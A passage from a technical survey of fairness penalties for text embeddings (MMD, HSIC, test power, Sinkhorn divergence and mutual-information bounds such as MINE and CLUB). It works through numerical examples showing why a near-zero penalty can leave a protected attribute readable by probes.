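(1 − κ₀)/n₀ + (1 − κ₁)/n₁

If both similarities are 0.6, the excess is 0.025 for an evenly split batch of 64 texts and 0.074 when only six of the 64 come from the smaller group. So the loss includes a sizeable penalty even when the encoder has removed the attribute completely.

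The encoder can reduce this excess by drawing the embeddings in a group closer together, which doesn't hide the group. In the example, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves group 1 from {1, 2} to {0.94, 1.99} with the biased estimate and to {0.91, 2.02} with the unbiased one. The group's average falls from 1.5 to 1.46 either way, but the points spread out less with the biased estimate, a difference that hardly matters in large batches.

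The unbiased estimate needs at least two texts from each group in a batch. If a group makes up 2% of the data, about 63% of random batches of 64 contain fewer than two of its texts. Sampling a fixed number of texts from each group avoids this but changes the mix of texts the task classifier trains on.

### The training loop

Each step of training with an MMD penalty works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of texts with their task labels and group labels, and encode them.
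2. Compute the task classifier's cross-entropy.
3. Compute the kernel for every pair of embeddings, and average the values within group 0, within group 1 and between the groups.
4. Add λ · MMD² to the cross-entropy, and update the encoder and the task classifier together.

Colombo and colleagues contrast this single loop with the nested loop of adversarial and mutual-information methods, in which an auxiliary network gets several updates for each update of the encoder. With MMD there is no second learning rate, no second architecture and no number of inner steps to choose. (Their 2022 paper calls the penalty MMD, but the kernel formula they compute is MMD².)

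The gain in speed is smaller. They timed each method with batches of 64 on one GPU. With BERT as the encoder, an epoch with MMD took 14% less time than one with their mutual-information penalty, but only 4% less than one with an adversary. With a small recurrent encoder, the reductions were 22% and 6%. These timings hardly support their conclusion that the older methods are difficult or even prohibitive on large datasets, and the simpler training loop is a better reason to use MMD.

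The computation needed for the penalty grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs of texts and a batch of 1,024 has 523,776, about 260 times as many. The penalty still takes little computation at ordinary batch sizes. Comparing 2,016 pairs of 768-number embeddings takes about 1.5 million multiplications, while BERT has about 110 million parameters and uses most of them on every token. For very large samples, Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose computation grows only linearly with the number of texts.

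Most researchers choose λ by trying several values, but two papers adjust it automatically. Shen and colleagues start from λ = 1, raise it when the unbiased estimate of MMD² is above zero and lower it otherwise. Zero is a sensible threshold because the unbiased estimate averages zero when the groups match, whereas the biased estimate would almost always stay above it. *Fair Representation Learning with Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance Constraint* (Lopotenco, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets a maximum MMD in advance and finds the weight by binary search. Its evidence consists of plots of 1,000 census records in which men and women look more mixed than before, which doesn't show how well a probe could tell them apart.

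### From a statistical test to the Variational Fair Autoencoder

In *Learning unbiased features*, Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014) put an MMD penalty on a hidden layer of a neural network so that a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, would work on reviews of another, such as kitchen equipment. The penalty made the two kinds of review look alike in that layer. It raised accuracy on all twelve pairs of products, by 0.9 to 6.7 points. They did not test whether a probe could still identify the product.

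A year later, Louizos and four co-authors, including Swersky, Li and Zemel, applied the penalty to fairness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015). Their model builds on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns the input into an embedding with random noise added and a decoder network reconstructs the input from it. The decoder also receives the protected attribute S directly, so the embedding doesn't need to carry it. Some information about S can still get into the embedding, especially when S is correlated with the task label, so they add the MMD penalty to remove it.

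Louizos and colleagues trained with batches of 100 and replaced the kernel computation with random Fourier features. They drew 500 random directions w and phases b, and used the values cos(w·z + b) as a finite approximation of φ(z). The penalty is then the squared distance between two average vectors, and the computation grows only linearly with batch size. They say this is typically much faster than the full computation. But it requires fewer multiplications only in batches of more than about 1,000 texts, because 100 texts need 50,000 projections and form only 4,950 pairs.

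Louizos and colleagues tested text only on the same product reviews, represented as counts of words and word pairs. They tried to hide the product category. After training, a random forest identified the category with 53% to 56% accuracy and logistic regression with 56% to 60%, where chance is 50%. An accuracy of 60% from a linear probe implies a total variation distance of about 0.2 or more, so the penalty left information that even a simple classifier could use, although Louizos and colleagues describe the results as close to chance.

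They also hid the direction of the light in photographs of faces. Logistic regression's accuracy at predicting which of five directions the light came from fell from 96% to 57%, still well above the 20% expected from random guessing, while accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to 85%. This is an easy case because lighting, unlike many protected attributes, is unrelated to the task label.

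The penalty is now common beyond text. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists MMD on embeddings among the standard fairness penalties, and *FnRGNN* (2025) applies it to networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph. Random Fourier features are still used in *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which computes a prototype for each group in that feature space and projects out the directions the prototypes span, instead of penalizing a distance.

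### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

MMD can be computed with many kernels, but some miss certain differences between the groups. With the linear kernel, the ordinary inner product z·z′, MMD is the distance between the groups' average embeddings, so it is zero for the square with each group at two opposite corners. A quadratic kernel compares means and variances but misses other differences.

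A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An MMD of exactly zero then means that the embedding is marginally independent of the protected attribute. Gretton and colleagues cite proofs that the Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic. For example, if each group occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1, the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an average similarity of 0.684 within each group and 0.607 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.155.

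The choice of kernel also affects training. In an experiment on the face photographs, Li and colleagues got 72% accuracy at identifying people without a penalty, 78% with a linear kernel and 82% with a Gaussian kernel. They chose the best result on the test set, so all three figures are somewhat optimistic. Colombo and colleagues tried a version of MMD that treats each group's embeddings as a Gaussian distribution, and it gave no protection against a probe, plausibly because it describes each group only by its mean and covariance.

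The guarantee applies only when the MMD between the full distributions is exactly zero, whereas training produces a small estimate from a finite batch. It also does not ensure that a kernel is easy to train with. Colombo and colleagues also tried a Laplacian kernel and reported optimization problems and poor trade-offs, although the standard Laplace kernel is characteristic.

### HSIC and unequal groups

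MMD compares two groups, while the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between any two variables. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) defines HSIC through MMD. For embeddings and group labels, HSIC is the MMD² between a large collection of embedding-label pairs and a copy with the labels shuffled at random. The kernel compares two pairs by multiplying the similarity of their embeddings by the similarity of their labels.

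Akbari and colleagues estimate it from n texts as

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

K holds the kernel values for all pairs of embeddings, and L holds those for all pairs of labels. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. The estimate is high when texts with similar embeddings also tend to have similar labels.

With two groups, HSIC is MMD² times a constant that depends on the group sizes. Let p be the share of group 1, and write the labels as the vectors (1, 0) for group 1 and (0, 1) for group 0. The linear label kernel is then 1 for two texts from the same group and 0 otherwise. HSIC is the squared length of the covariance between φ(Z) and the label vector, which has one part for each entry of the label. With μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀ as the overall average of φ(Z), the parts are

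group 1: pμ₁ − pμ = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

group 0: (1 − p)μ₀ − (1 − p)μ = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

Both have the same squared length, and adding them gives

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

The constant 2p²(1 − p)² is 0.125 for equal groups and 0.0162 when one group makes up 10% of the data, so the same difference between the groups' embeddings gives a penalty about 7.7 times smaller in the second case. A λ tuned on balanced data therefore gives much weaker protection when reused on data with a small minority, which is often the group the penalty is meant to protect. Dividing HSIC by this constant, or using MMD directly, removes the effect but doesn't make the estimate less noisy, because the batch still contains few texts from the smaller group.

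### Attributes with many values

Some researchers penalize the MMD between every pair of groups. Five age bands have 10 pairs, and 50 countries of origin would have 1,225. Li and colleagues avoided this by comparing each group with the average over everyone, and Louizos and colleagues did the same for attributes with more than two values. HSIC with the one-hot labels comes out as a weighted version of the same sum:

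HSIC = the sum over groups of pₛ² · ‖μₛ − μ‖²

where pₛ is the share of group s and μₛ its average of φ(Z). The weights cause the same problem as before. A group with 2% of the texts has a weight of 0.0004, and one with 40% has a weight 400 times larger. A label kernel that equals 1/pₛ² for two texts from group s, and 0 for texts from different groups, makes the weights equal again.

Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, prove that, for an attribute with separate categories, HSIC is a weighted sum of the MMD² values between pairs of groups. They describe the Variational Fair Autoencoder's penalty as a special case. They were more interested in attributes without categories, such as the direction of the light in face photographs. Earlier researchers had sorted the directions into five groups, but Lopez and colleagues fed the direction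 itself into the label kernel. Age could be handled the same way. A cut-off at 35 treats people aged 34 and 36 as no more alike than people aged 20 and 60, whereas a Gaussian kernel on age would give the first pair a high similarity.

In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) compute only one distance per step, however many groups there are. They draw the same number of examples from each group, split each group's examples at a random point, and put the first part in one batch and the rest in another. The two batches then contain the groups in different proportions. If the embedding has the same distribution in every group, it also has the same distribution in both batches, whatever the proportions, so they use the distance between the batches as the penalty.

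The synthetic test by Chevalley and colleagues also shows that too large a λ can hurt task accuracy. At λ = 10, a linear probe for the attribute scored 50%, but task accuracy was only 54.2%. They explain the low accuracy by a strong correlation between task label and attribute. However, their program draws the two independently, and one of its three input features depends only on the task label. An encoder that kept just that feature would reveal nothing about the attribute and could still predict the task label with 69% accuracy, so most of the loss in accuracy was avoidable. An encoder that gives every text the same embedding also has an MMD of zero, and a large λ pushes training in that direction.

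### Sinkhorn divergence

Colombo and colleagues also tested the Sinkhorn divergence, which fits into the same training loop. It is based on the optimal transport distance, the smallest average distance that one group's embeddings must move to match the other's. In the four-point example that distance is 1. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to n³ log n, and the Sinkhorn algorithm reduces this to about n² by adding an entropy term with weight ε. The entropy term also gives a group a nonzero distance from itself, so the divergence subtracts half of each group's distance from itself. Like MMD, the divergence needs no auxiliary network, and with BERT an epoch took only about 1% longer. It requires tuning ε instead of MMD's bandwidth. The main difference is that the transport distance keeps growing as the groups move farther apart, while MMD with a Gaussian kernel levels off and provides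 almost no gradient.

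## Why a near-zero discrepancy can leave the attribute readable

With a characteristic kernel, the attribute is guaranteed to be hidden only if MMD is exactly zero. Training stops at a small positive value that depends on the kernel's bandwidth and the scale of the embeddings, as well as on how well the encoder has hidden the attribute.

### A perfectly readable attribute with a tiny penalty

Suppose the embedding is a single number. Every text in group 0 sits at 0, while half of group 1 sits at −1 and the other half at +1. A probe that checks whether the number is zero is right every time, so the total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ,

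MMD² = 1 + ½(1 + exp(−2/σ²)) − 2 exp(−1/(2σ²))

The first two terms are the average similarities within group 0 and group 1, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. MMD² is 0.355 at σ = 1 and 0.000074 at σ = 10. The table also gives MMD² for a simpler case with all of group 1 at +1, so the groups' means differ. The last column gives the slope in the original example, or how fast MMD² falls as group 1's two points start to move towards 0.

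| Bandwidth | MMD², group 1 at −1 and +1 | MMD², group 1 at +1 only | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.787 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.000074 | 0.00998 | 0.0003 |

At σ = 10 every distance is small compared with the bandwidth, and the kernel is close to 1 − ‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²). MMD² then reduces to the squared distance between the groups' means, divided by σ², so a wide Gaussian kernel mostly compares means. In the example both means are zero, which leaves only a much smaller term, about 3/(4σ⁴). The penalty is 134 times larger in the simpler case, where the means differ, although the attribute is equally readable in both.

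A very narrow kernel can produce a large penalty but no useful gradient for the encoder. At σ = 0.1 the penalty is large, but the points are ten bandwidths apart, so moving them slightly barely changes it. Real embeddings are nearly all distinct, so a narrow enough kernel gives every pair of different texts a similarity near zero. The unbiased estimate is then about 0 whatever the encoder does, and the biased one stays at 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, or 0.0625 with 32 texts per group.

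### Shrinking the embeddings

The Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to bandwidth, so dividing every embedding by ten has the same effect as making the kernel ten times wider. At σ = 1, this scaling cuts the penalty in the example from 0.355 to 0.000074. The task classifier can make the same predictions as before by multiplying its weights by ten, so the total loss falls. The attribute remains as readable as before because a probe can also multiply its weights by ten.

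The earlier one-number example, with the groups at +a and −a, has this weakness too. Gradient descent shrank a to 0.02, but the groups still don't overlap, so a probe with large enough weights can separate them with 100% accuracy unless a is exactly zero.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages shrinking the embeddings because the task classifier needs larger weights to use smaller embeddings. But weight decay on the probe can mislead the experimenter, since the probe may then miss an attribute that is still readable in the shrunken embeddings. Rescaling the embeddings to a standard spread before training the probe avoids this.

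### Remedies

Normalizing every embedding to length 1 stops the encoder from shrinking all of them, but it can still make the differences between them small. If it outputs the pair (10, z) instead of z, normalization turns this into roughly (1, z/10), and the groups are again a tenth as far apart.

Another remedy resets the bandwidth at each step to the median distance between embeddings in the batch. In the example with equal groups, the median distance is 1, so MMD² is 0.355. Shrinking the embeddings doesn't change this value because the bandwidth shrinks with them. But the bandwidth needs a floor to avoid division by zero if the embeddings collapse to a point, and once the median distance falls below that floor, shrinking the embeddings lowers MMD² again. With a floor of 0.1, an encoder that moves group 1 to ±0.01 brings MMD² back to 0.000074.

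The median distance can also be too wide a bandwidth. Suppose the embeddings of three equally common professions sit 20 apart, and the pattern from the example appears within each profession, along a separate coordinate. Two-thirds of all pairs come from different professions, so the median distance is about 20. With σ set to that median, MMD² is 0.0000035, compared with 0.118 at σ = 1. An encoder that separates the professions well, as its main task requires, therefore makes the penalty less sensitive to gender within each profession.

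Averaging Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths helps, because MMD² is then the average of the values at each bandwidth, and a difference that shows at any one of them contributes to the penalty. Using bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10 times the median raises MMD² in the three-profession case more than a thousandfold, to about 0.004. If the bandwidths are fixed, however, an encoder can still shrink the embeddings to a scale below the smallest bandwidth.

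*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* argues that MMD can be large merely because the groups' variances differ, and proposes a penalty based on the angle between the groups' average vectors in the kernel's feature space. The paper applies this penalty to predictions and tests it on tabular and image data. The penalty doesn't solve the bandwidth problem, since in the example it falls from 0.43 at σ = 1 to 0.00005 at σ = 10.

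### Small batches and many dimensions

A small true value is also hard to distinguish from noise. With batches of 32 texts from each group in the example, the unbiased estimate of MMD² at σ = 10 has a standard deviation of 0.00044, six times the true value, and 62% of batches give a negative estimate even though the attribute is perfectly readable. At σ = 1 the estimate never falls below 0.34. Gradient descent averages over many batches, so noise doesn't make the penalty useless, but a low estimate from one batch is poor evidence that the encoder has hidden the attribute.

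High dimensions make this worse. Suppose one of the 768 numbers in a BERT embedding follows the example and the other 767 are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The median distance is about 39, and at that bandwidth MMD² is about 0.0000002. With 32 texts per group, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly 5,000 times larger. A narrow kernel doesn't help, since at σ = 1 practically every pair of texts has a similarity of zero. A probe with enough data could still learn to use the one informative number.

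*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) proves that the error of an MMD-based estimate, meaning its gap from the true value, need not grow with the embedding's dimension. This doesn't contradict the 768-number example, where the true value itself is tiny.

### Minimizing the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, replace the raw MMD with the power of a statistical test, which is the probability that the test detects a difference between the groups. The test estimates MMD² from m texts per group and reports a difference if the estimate exceeds a threshold c/m. For large m,

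power ≈ Φ((MMD² − c/m) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the estimate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing by s puts the discrepancy in units of its own noise.

To get powerful tests, earlier researchers maximized MMD²/s and ignored the threshold. That is harmless when the difference between groups is large, but it doesn't work for hiding an attribute. Without the threshold, the formula gives a power of at least 50% even when the groups are identical, whereas a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should report a difference between identical groups only 5% of the time.

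The threshold also matters because Deka and Sutherland want a test on the task label to keep high power while the test on the protected attribute loses power. If the objective is a difference between two ratios MMD²/s, training can improve it by further separating task labels that are already easy to tell apart. If the objective uses power instead, which cannot exceed 100%, most of the remaining gain comes from hiding the attribute once the task labels are well separated.

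The usual way to find the threshold is to shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the estimate. Deka and Sutherland found that this took perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications. It also rarely brought the power for the protected attribute below about 50%, because the threshold and the estimate came from the same texts and were strongly dependent. They turned to block tests, which split the data into b blocks, compute MMD² in each and average the results. The average is approximately normal, so the threshold becomes a constant:

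power ≈ Φ(√b · MMD² / s_B − 1.64)

Here s_B is the standard deviation within one block, and 1.64 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. Identical groups now produce false alarms at the intended rate. Training uses only this formula and does not split the batch into blocks.

With only one kernel, power can miss the same differences between groups that MMD misses. In the example, treating the 32 texts per group as a single block gives a power of about 100% at σ = 1 and 7% at σ = 10. Deka and Sutherland therefore compute the power for a grid of Gaussian kernels and penalize the highest, so that the penalty also covers differences at scales that a single kernel would miss.

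Deka and Sutherland tested the method on three tables of personal records, but not on text. They hid gender in income data, race in criminal records and age in health-insurance claims. With strong enough penalties, neural-network probes scored no better than always guessing the larger group, which gives 50% for gender, 66% for race and 76% for age. Probes also did no better than this on embeddings from sIPM, a method that compares groups using a small family of sigmoid functions. On embeddings from an adversarial method and a mutual-information method, the probes reached 100%. The gender result is the strongest because only that dataset had groups of equal size. Deka and Sutherland also trained a kernel to tell the groups apart and found this test far more sensitive than probe accuracy.

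The embeddings also worked for new tasks. Deka and Sutherland used the health-data embeddings to predict five medical conditions not used in training, using classifiers trained without regard to fairness. Their better version, which compares people who share a task label, gave accuracies of 67% to 73%, and the rates of positive predictions for the two age groups differed by 4 to 18 percentage points. The sIPM embeddings were slightly more accurate but had gaps of 15 to 46 points.

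An ablation on the income data supports using power instead of MMD. Penalizing MMD divided by its standard deviation made the embeddings perfectly fair, but they predicted income no better than chance. This fits the idea that a penalty that levels off interferes less with the task.

### How much the bandwidth matters in practice

Two recent studies, neither on text, found little sensitivity to bandwidth. Kong and colleagues hid continuous attributes such as age in tables and social-network data, and got similar results for bandwidths from 0.8 to 1.5. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, used an HSIC penalty on photographs of faces. Without the penalty, the rates of positive predictions for the two groups differed by 52.8 points. Bandwidths from 2 to 10 reduced this gap to between 18.3 and 24.7 points, with the best result at 5. A Laplacian kernel reduced the gap only to 35.4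 points, which is consistent with Colombo and colleagues' poor results with that kernel on text.

These results are consistent with the example. MMD² there falls from 0.61 at σ = 0.8 to 0.10 at σ = 1.5, and a larger λ can make up for that sixfold drop. The fivefold range on the photographs is more informative, but whether a bandwidth of 10 is wide depends on how far apart the embeddings are.

The studies also measured different things. Kong and colleagues put a linear layer on top of the embedding, and its average output depends only on the embedding's mean. A wide kernel matches means well, so it can equalize the model's average outputs across groups while a nonlinear probe still recovers the attribute. A better test would vary the bandwidth and measure leakage from text embeddings with several nonlinear probes.

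*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and FairCLIP fine-tunes it with a penalty on differences between groups' scores. The reproduction trained FairCLIP on eye scans paired with clinical notes. The original penalty is a Sinkhorn distance, and the reproduction also tested MMD, with weights of 200 for a Gaussian kernel and 500 for a Laplacian one. The measured distances hardly changed. For Asian patients, the Gaussian MMD was 0.0028 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0031 with the penalty on race. For Black patients, it was 0.0015 without the penalty and 0.0014 with it.

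The distances were already small before any fine-tuning, as they would be if the kernel were too wide for the scores. But the training settings are another possible explanation. The hyperparameter search selected only for diagnostic accuracy, and it chose learning rates for the two MMD penalties about 8 and 40 times lower than for the Sinkhorn version. (The paper omits the minus signs from the exponents of these rates.) A model that barely changes during training can't reduce its penalty much, however large the penalty's weight λ is. The experiment therefore shows that a large λ doesn't guarantee that the penalty will work, but it is weak evidence against MMD itself.

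The Sinkhorn results from the original code are more troubling. For Asian patients, the distance was about 4,800 after ordinary fine-tuning and 29 with the penalty on race. Yet the gap between racial groups' predictions went from 8.8 to 11.8 points, well within the variation between runs. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, fell from 70.1% to 66.3%. The Sinkhorn distance also shrinks when all the scores shrink, which could explain some of its drop, though Bakker and colleagues did not test this.

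### Whether a small nonzero MMD guarantees anything

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, object that MMD optimizes fairness only indirectly and "can misalign with true fairness goals". The fairness bounds they use are based on total variation distance (TV), which limits how differently any classifier can treat the groups. A small MMD does not guarantee a small TV. In the example, TV is 1 even though MMD² is 0.000074.

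A small MMD doesn't prove that the attribute is hidden, but a large one does prove that it leaks. With a Gaussian kernel, the functions that MMD allows have values between −1 and 1, so MMD is at most 2 · TV. An MMD² of 0.355 means an MMD of 0.596 and a TV of at least 0.298, so with groups of equal size some probe must reach at least 65% accuracy.

Guarantees at nonzero MMD do exist for restricted kinds of model. If a prediction function f has norm ‖f‖ in the kernel's space, its average score differs between two groups by at most ‖f‖ · MMD, which follows directly from the definition. Kong and colleagues prove a more general bound for continuous attributes. In the two-group case it becomes

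gap in average score ≤ MMD + 2κ

where κ is the largest error made when approximating f by a function of norm at most 1.

In the example, MMD is 0.0086 at σ = 10, so every function of norm at most 1 gives the two groups almost the same average score. A function that scores group 0 as 0 and group 1 as 1 needs a norm of at least 116. For that function, 2κ is at least 0.991, so the bound allows a gap of 1 and rules nothing out. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results are valid only for smooth prediction models.

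The bound also applies to average scores, not to decisions based on them. One function of norm 1 scores every text in group 0 exactly 0.0086 higher than every text in group 1. If an employer interviews everyone above a cut-off between those two scores, everyone in group 0 gets an interview and nobody in group 1 does.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound for any number of groups, but only for a linear classifier and an HSIC with linear kernels. The bound includes the size of the classifier's largest weight, so shrinking the embeddings doesn't tighten it, because dividing them by ten divides the HSIC term by ten and multiplies the weight by ten. It is loose for small groups, since its constant can reach 71 when the smallest group makes up 2% of the data. It also concerns average outputs and doesn't apply to the Gaussian kernel they use in training. For nonlinear probes, they have a guarantee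 only when HSIC is exactly zero. Simai and colleagues, who use HSIC in an autoencoder for language-model embeddings, acknowledge that training on finite samples may not reach the independence their theorem assumes.

The objection by Sinigaglia and colleagues therefore holds for arbitrary classifiers but is too strong for smooth ones. The same objection applies to their own general penalty, which compares each group's characteristic function (the average of exp(i t·z)) with that of a standard normal distribution at random values of t. If t follows a standard normal distribution, the penalty is exactly an MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The fixed target does have an advantage, because shrinking the embeddings makes them no longer match it and raises the penalty. For formal guarantees, they use a simplified version that covers only common classification models.

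Adding noise to the embedding is a more general solution. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that a finite sample can certify how equally any classifier will treat the groups only if the embedding carries finite information about the input, as measured by a variant of mutual information based on the chi-squared divergence. They meet this condition by adding random noise to the embedding. In the example, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the best possible probe accuracy from 100% to about 60%. If the encoder first shrinks the embeddings tenfold, the best accuracy falls to 50.1%, so shrinking now does hide the attribute. However, the same noise also affects the task information, so shrinking the embeddings now makes that information harder to recover too.

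## Mutual information as a training penalty

The mutual information (MI) between the embeddings and the protected attribute doesn't depend on the embeddings' scale. Dividing every embedding by ten leaves it unchanged, as does any other reversible transformation, because a probe can undo the change. A small MI also limits how well any probe can predict the attribute, whereas a small MMD limits only smooth probes. But nobody can compute the MI of real text embeddings exactly, so training has to use an estimate, and the estimates bring back some of the problems of adversarial training.

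### How much a hundredth of a bit allows

MI is the drop in uncertainty about the group S when Z is known, H(S) − H(S|Z). In the earlier example, three regions contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A's texts and 30%, 30% and 40% of group B's. The groups are equal in size, so H(S) is 1 bit. A text in the first region comes from group A with probability 62.5%, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty. In the second region, the groups are equally likely, so the full bit remains. In the third, the probability of group A is 33.3%, which leaves 0.918 bits. The regions hold 40%, 30% and 30% of all texts, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.957 bits and the MI is 0.043 bits.

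That looks like almost nothing, yet the best probe in this example scores 60%. In general, a probe with accuracy a leaves at most h(a) bits of uncertainty, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). With equal groups, MI is therefore at least 1 − h(a), which limits the accuracy that a given MI allows:

| MI in bits | Highest accuracy any probe can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
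| 0.03 | 60% |
| 0.19 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

A probe predicted race with 56.0% accuracy from Elazar and Goldberg's adversarially trained sentiment encoder, so the encoder may have carried as little as 0.01 bits of information about race. To improve on that, an MI penalty has to be accurate enough to distinguish 0.01 bits from zero, where the maximum is 1 bit.

An MI of 0.01 bits can also mean that 1% of the texts reveal their group completely and the other 99% reveal nothing. The best probe then scores only 50.5%, which looks excellent even though the group of everyone who wrote a text in that 1% is fully exposed.

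### Why lower bounds don't help

H(S|Z) depends on the true probability of each group given each embedding. We can't estimate this probability by counting because hardly any two embeddings coincide, which also makes TV hard to estimate from a batch. A naive count gives an MI of 1 bit whatever the encoder does, so most methods train an auxiliary network that generalises from one embedding to similar ones.

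A well-known example is MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. A network T gives a score to an embedding and a group label. MINE compares matched pairs, in which the label belongs to the embedding's own text, with shuffled pairs, in which it comes from a randomly chosen text:

MINE = average of T over matched pairs − log(average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs)

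Write C for the average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs. Then r(z,s) = p(z)p(s) exp(T)/C is a probability distribution, and substituting it into the formula gives

MINE = I(Z;S) − KL(p(z,s) ‖ r(z,s))

KL is never negative, so MINE never exceeds the MI, and training T to maximise MINE brings it closer to the MI. That suits researchers who want to increase MI. Belghazi and colleagues also propose MINE for decreasing MI, but there it has the same weakness as the adversary's bound, because an encoder can lower the estimate by making T worse. If T gives every pair a score of zero, MINE is zero however much the embedding reveals.

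An upper bound avoids this problem because the MI can never exceed it. If training brings the bound down to 0.01 bits, no probe can exceed 56% accuracy.

### Reconstructing the text from the embedding and the group

The encoder's only input is the text X, so the embedding Z can't carry more information about the group S than about the text: I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X). Penalising I(Z;X) would hide the group, but it would also remove everything else. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) derives a tighter bound that lets the embedding keep information unrelated to the group.

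The information that Z carries about the text and the group together splits up in two ways:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S|X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S)

For someone who already has the text, the embedding adds nothing about the group, because the encoder computed it from the text alone. So I(Z;S|X) = 0. Writing I(Z;X|S) as H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S) and rearranging gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S)

H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the text for someone who knows both the embedding and the group. If a decoder network reconstructs the text's features from Z and S, its cross-entropy is at least that large, so

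I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + decoder's loss

The penalty increases with the amount of information in the embedding and decreases with how much that information helps the decoder. Since the decoder already receives S, storing S in the embedding increases the penalty with no offsetting reduction.

Unlike MINE, this stays a bound however bad the network is. Suppose each text consists of two independent coin flips, one for the group and one for the task, and the embedding keeps only the task flip. Then I(Z;X) and H(X|S) are both 1 bit. A trained decoder has zero loss, so the bound is 0 bits, which is correct. An untrained decoder guesses the task flip at 50/50 and has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound is 1 bit. That is too high, but overestimating the leakage can't make a leaky embedding look safe.

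I(Z;X) still needs an estimate. Moyer and colleagues use an encoder that adds Gaussian noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every text, the KL divergence between the embedding distributions of two texts is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Averaging this over all pairs of texts gives an upper bound on I(Z;X), so the whole expression remains an upper bound, apart from sampling error. The bound can be loose. If the text carries no information except the group, the two groups' embeddings are centered at +1 and −1, and σ = 1, the bound is 1.44 bits while the true MI is 0.49 bits. With centers at +3 and −3, the bound is 13 bits, although the MI cannot exceed 1 bit.

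Another problem is that H(X|S) is an unknown constant. Training can ignore it, since constants don't affect gradients, but without it nobody can tell whether the bound is 0.01 bits or 10. The decoder's loss on a text may also be far larger than 1 bit, so a decoder slightly worse than the ideal one can loosen the bound by more than the MI's whole range.

Moyer and colleagues tested the method on tables of personal records, not text embeddings. On census data, a new classifier predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy, compared with about 88% for both the Variational Fair Autoencoder and an adversarial method. Always guessing the majority gender gives 67.5%. Accuracy on the income task was 84.2%, matching the better of the other two methods. The method clearly removed more information about gender than the other two, but much of it remained.

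### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, also compare matched pairs with shuffled ones, but they use the logarithm of the probability of the label given the embedding:

CLUB = average of log p(s|z) over matched pairs − average of log p(s|z) over shuffled pairs

The name stands for contrastive log-ratio upper bound. To see why it is one, compare it with the MI, which equals the same average over matched pairs minus the average of log p(s). The difference is

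CLUB − I(Z;S) = average over s of [log p(s) − average over z of log p(s|z)]

The marginal p(s) is the average of p(s|z) over all embeddings, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. So CLUB is never smaller than the true MI, and the two are equal only when Z and S are independent. In the three-region example, CLUB is 0.087 bits, about twice the true MI.

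All this assumes that p(s|z) is known, which for text embeddings it never is. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a network q(s|z), trained to predict the label from the embedding, and acknowledge that the result may no longer be an upper bound. Their proof rests on the identity

CLUB with q − I(Z;S) = KL(p(z)p(s) ‖ p(z)q(s|z)) − KL(p(z,s) ‖ p(z)q(s|z))

CLUB is an upper bound on MI only if the network fits the matched pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones. An untrained network that always assigns each group a probability of ½ fits balanced shuffled pairs perfectly. The average log-likelihood is then log ½ for both matched and shuffled pairs, so CLUB is zero even if the embedding completely determines the group and the MI is 1 bit.

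Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the network's average KL error is at most ε, CLUB either remains an upper bound or is wrong by no more than ε. This guarantee is hard to apply because the error is the network's cross-entropy minus H(S|Z), which we don't know. If the network has a loss of 1 bit per text, an experimenter can't tell whether the embedding contains no information about the group or the network has failed to find it.

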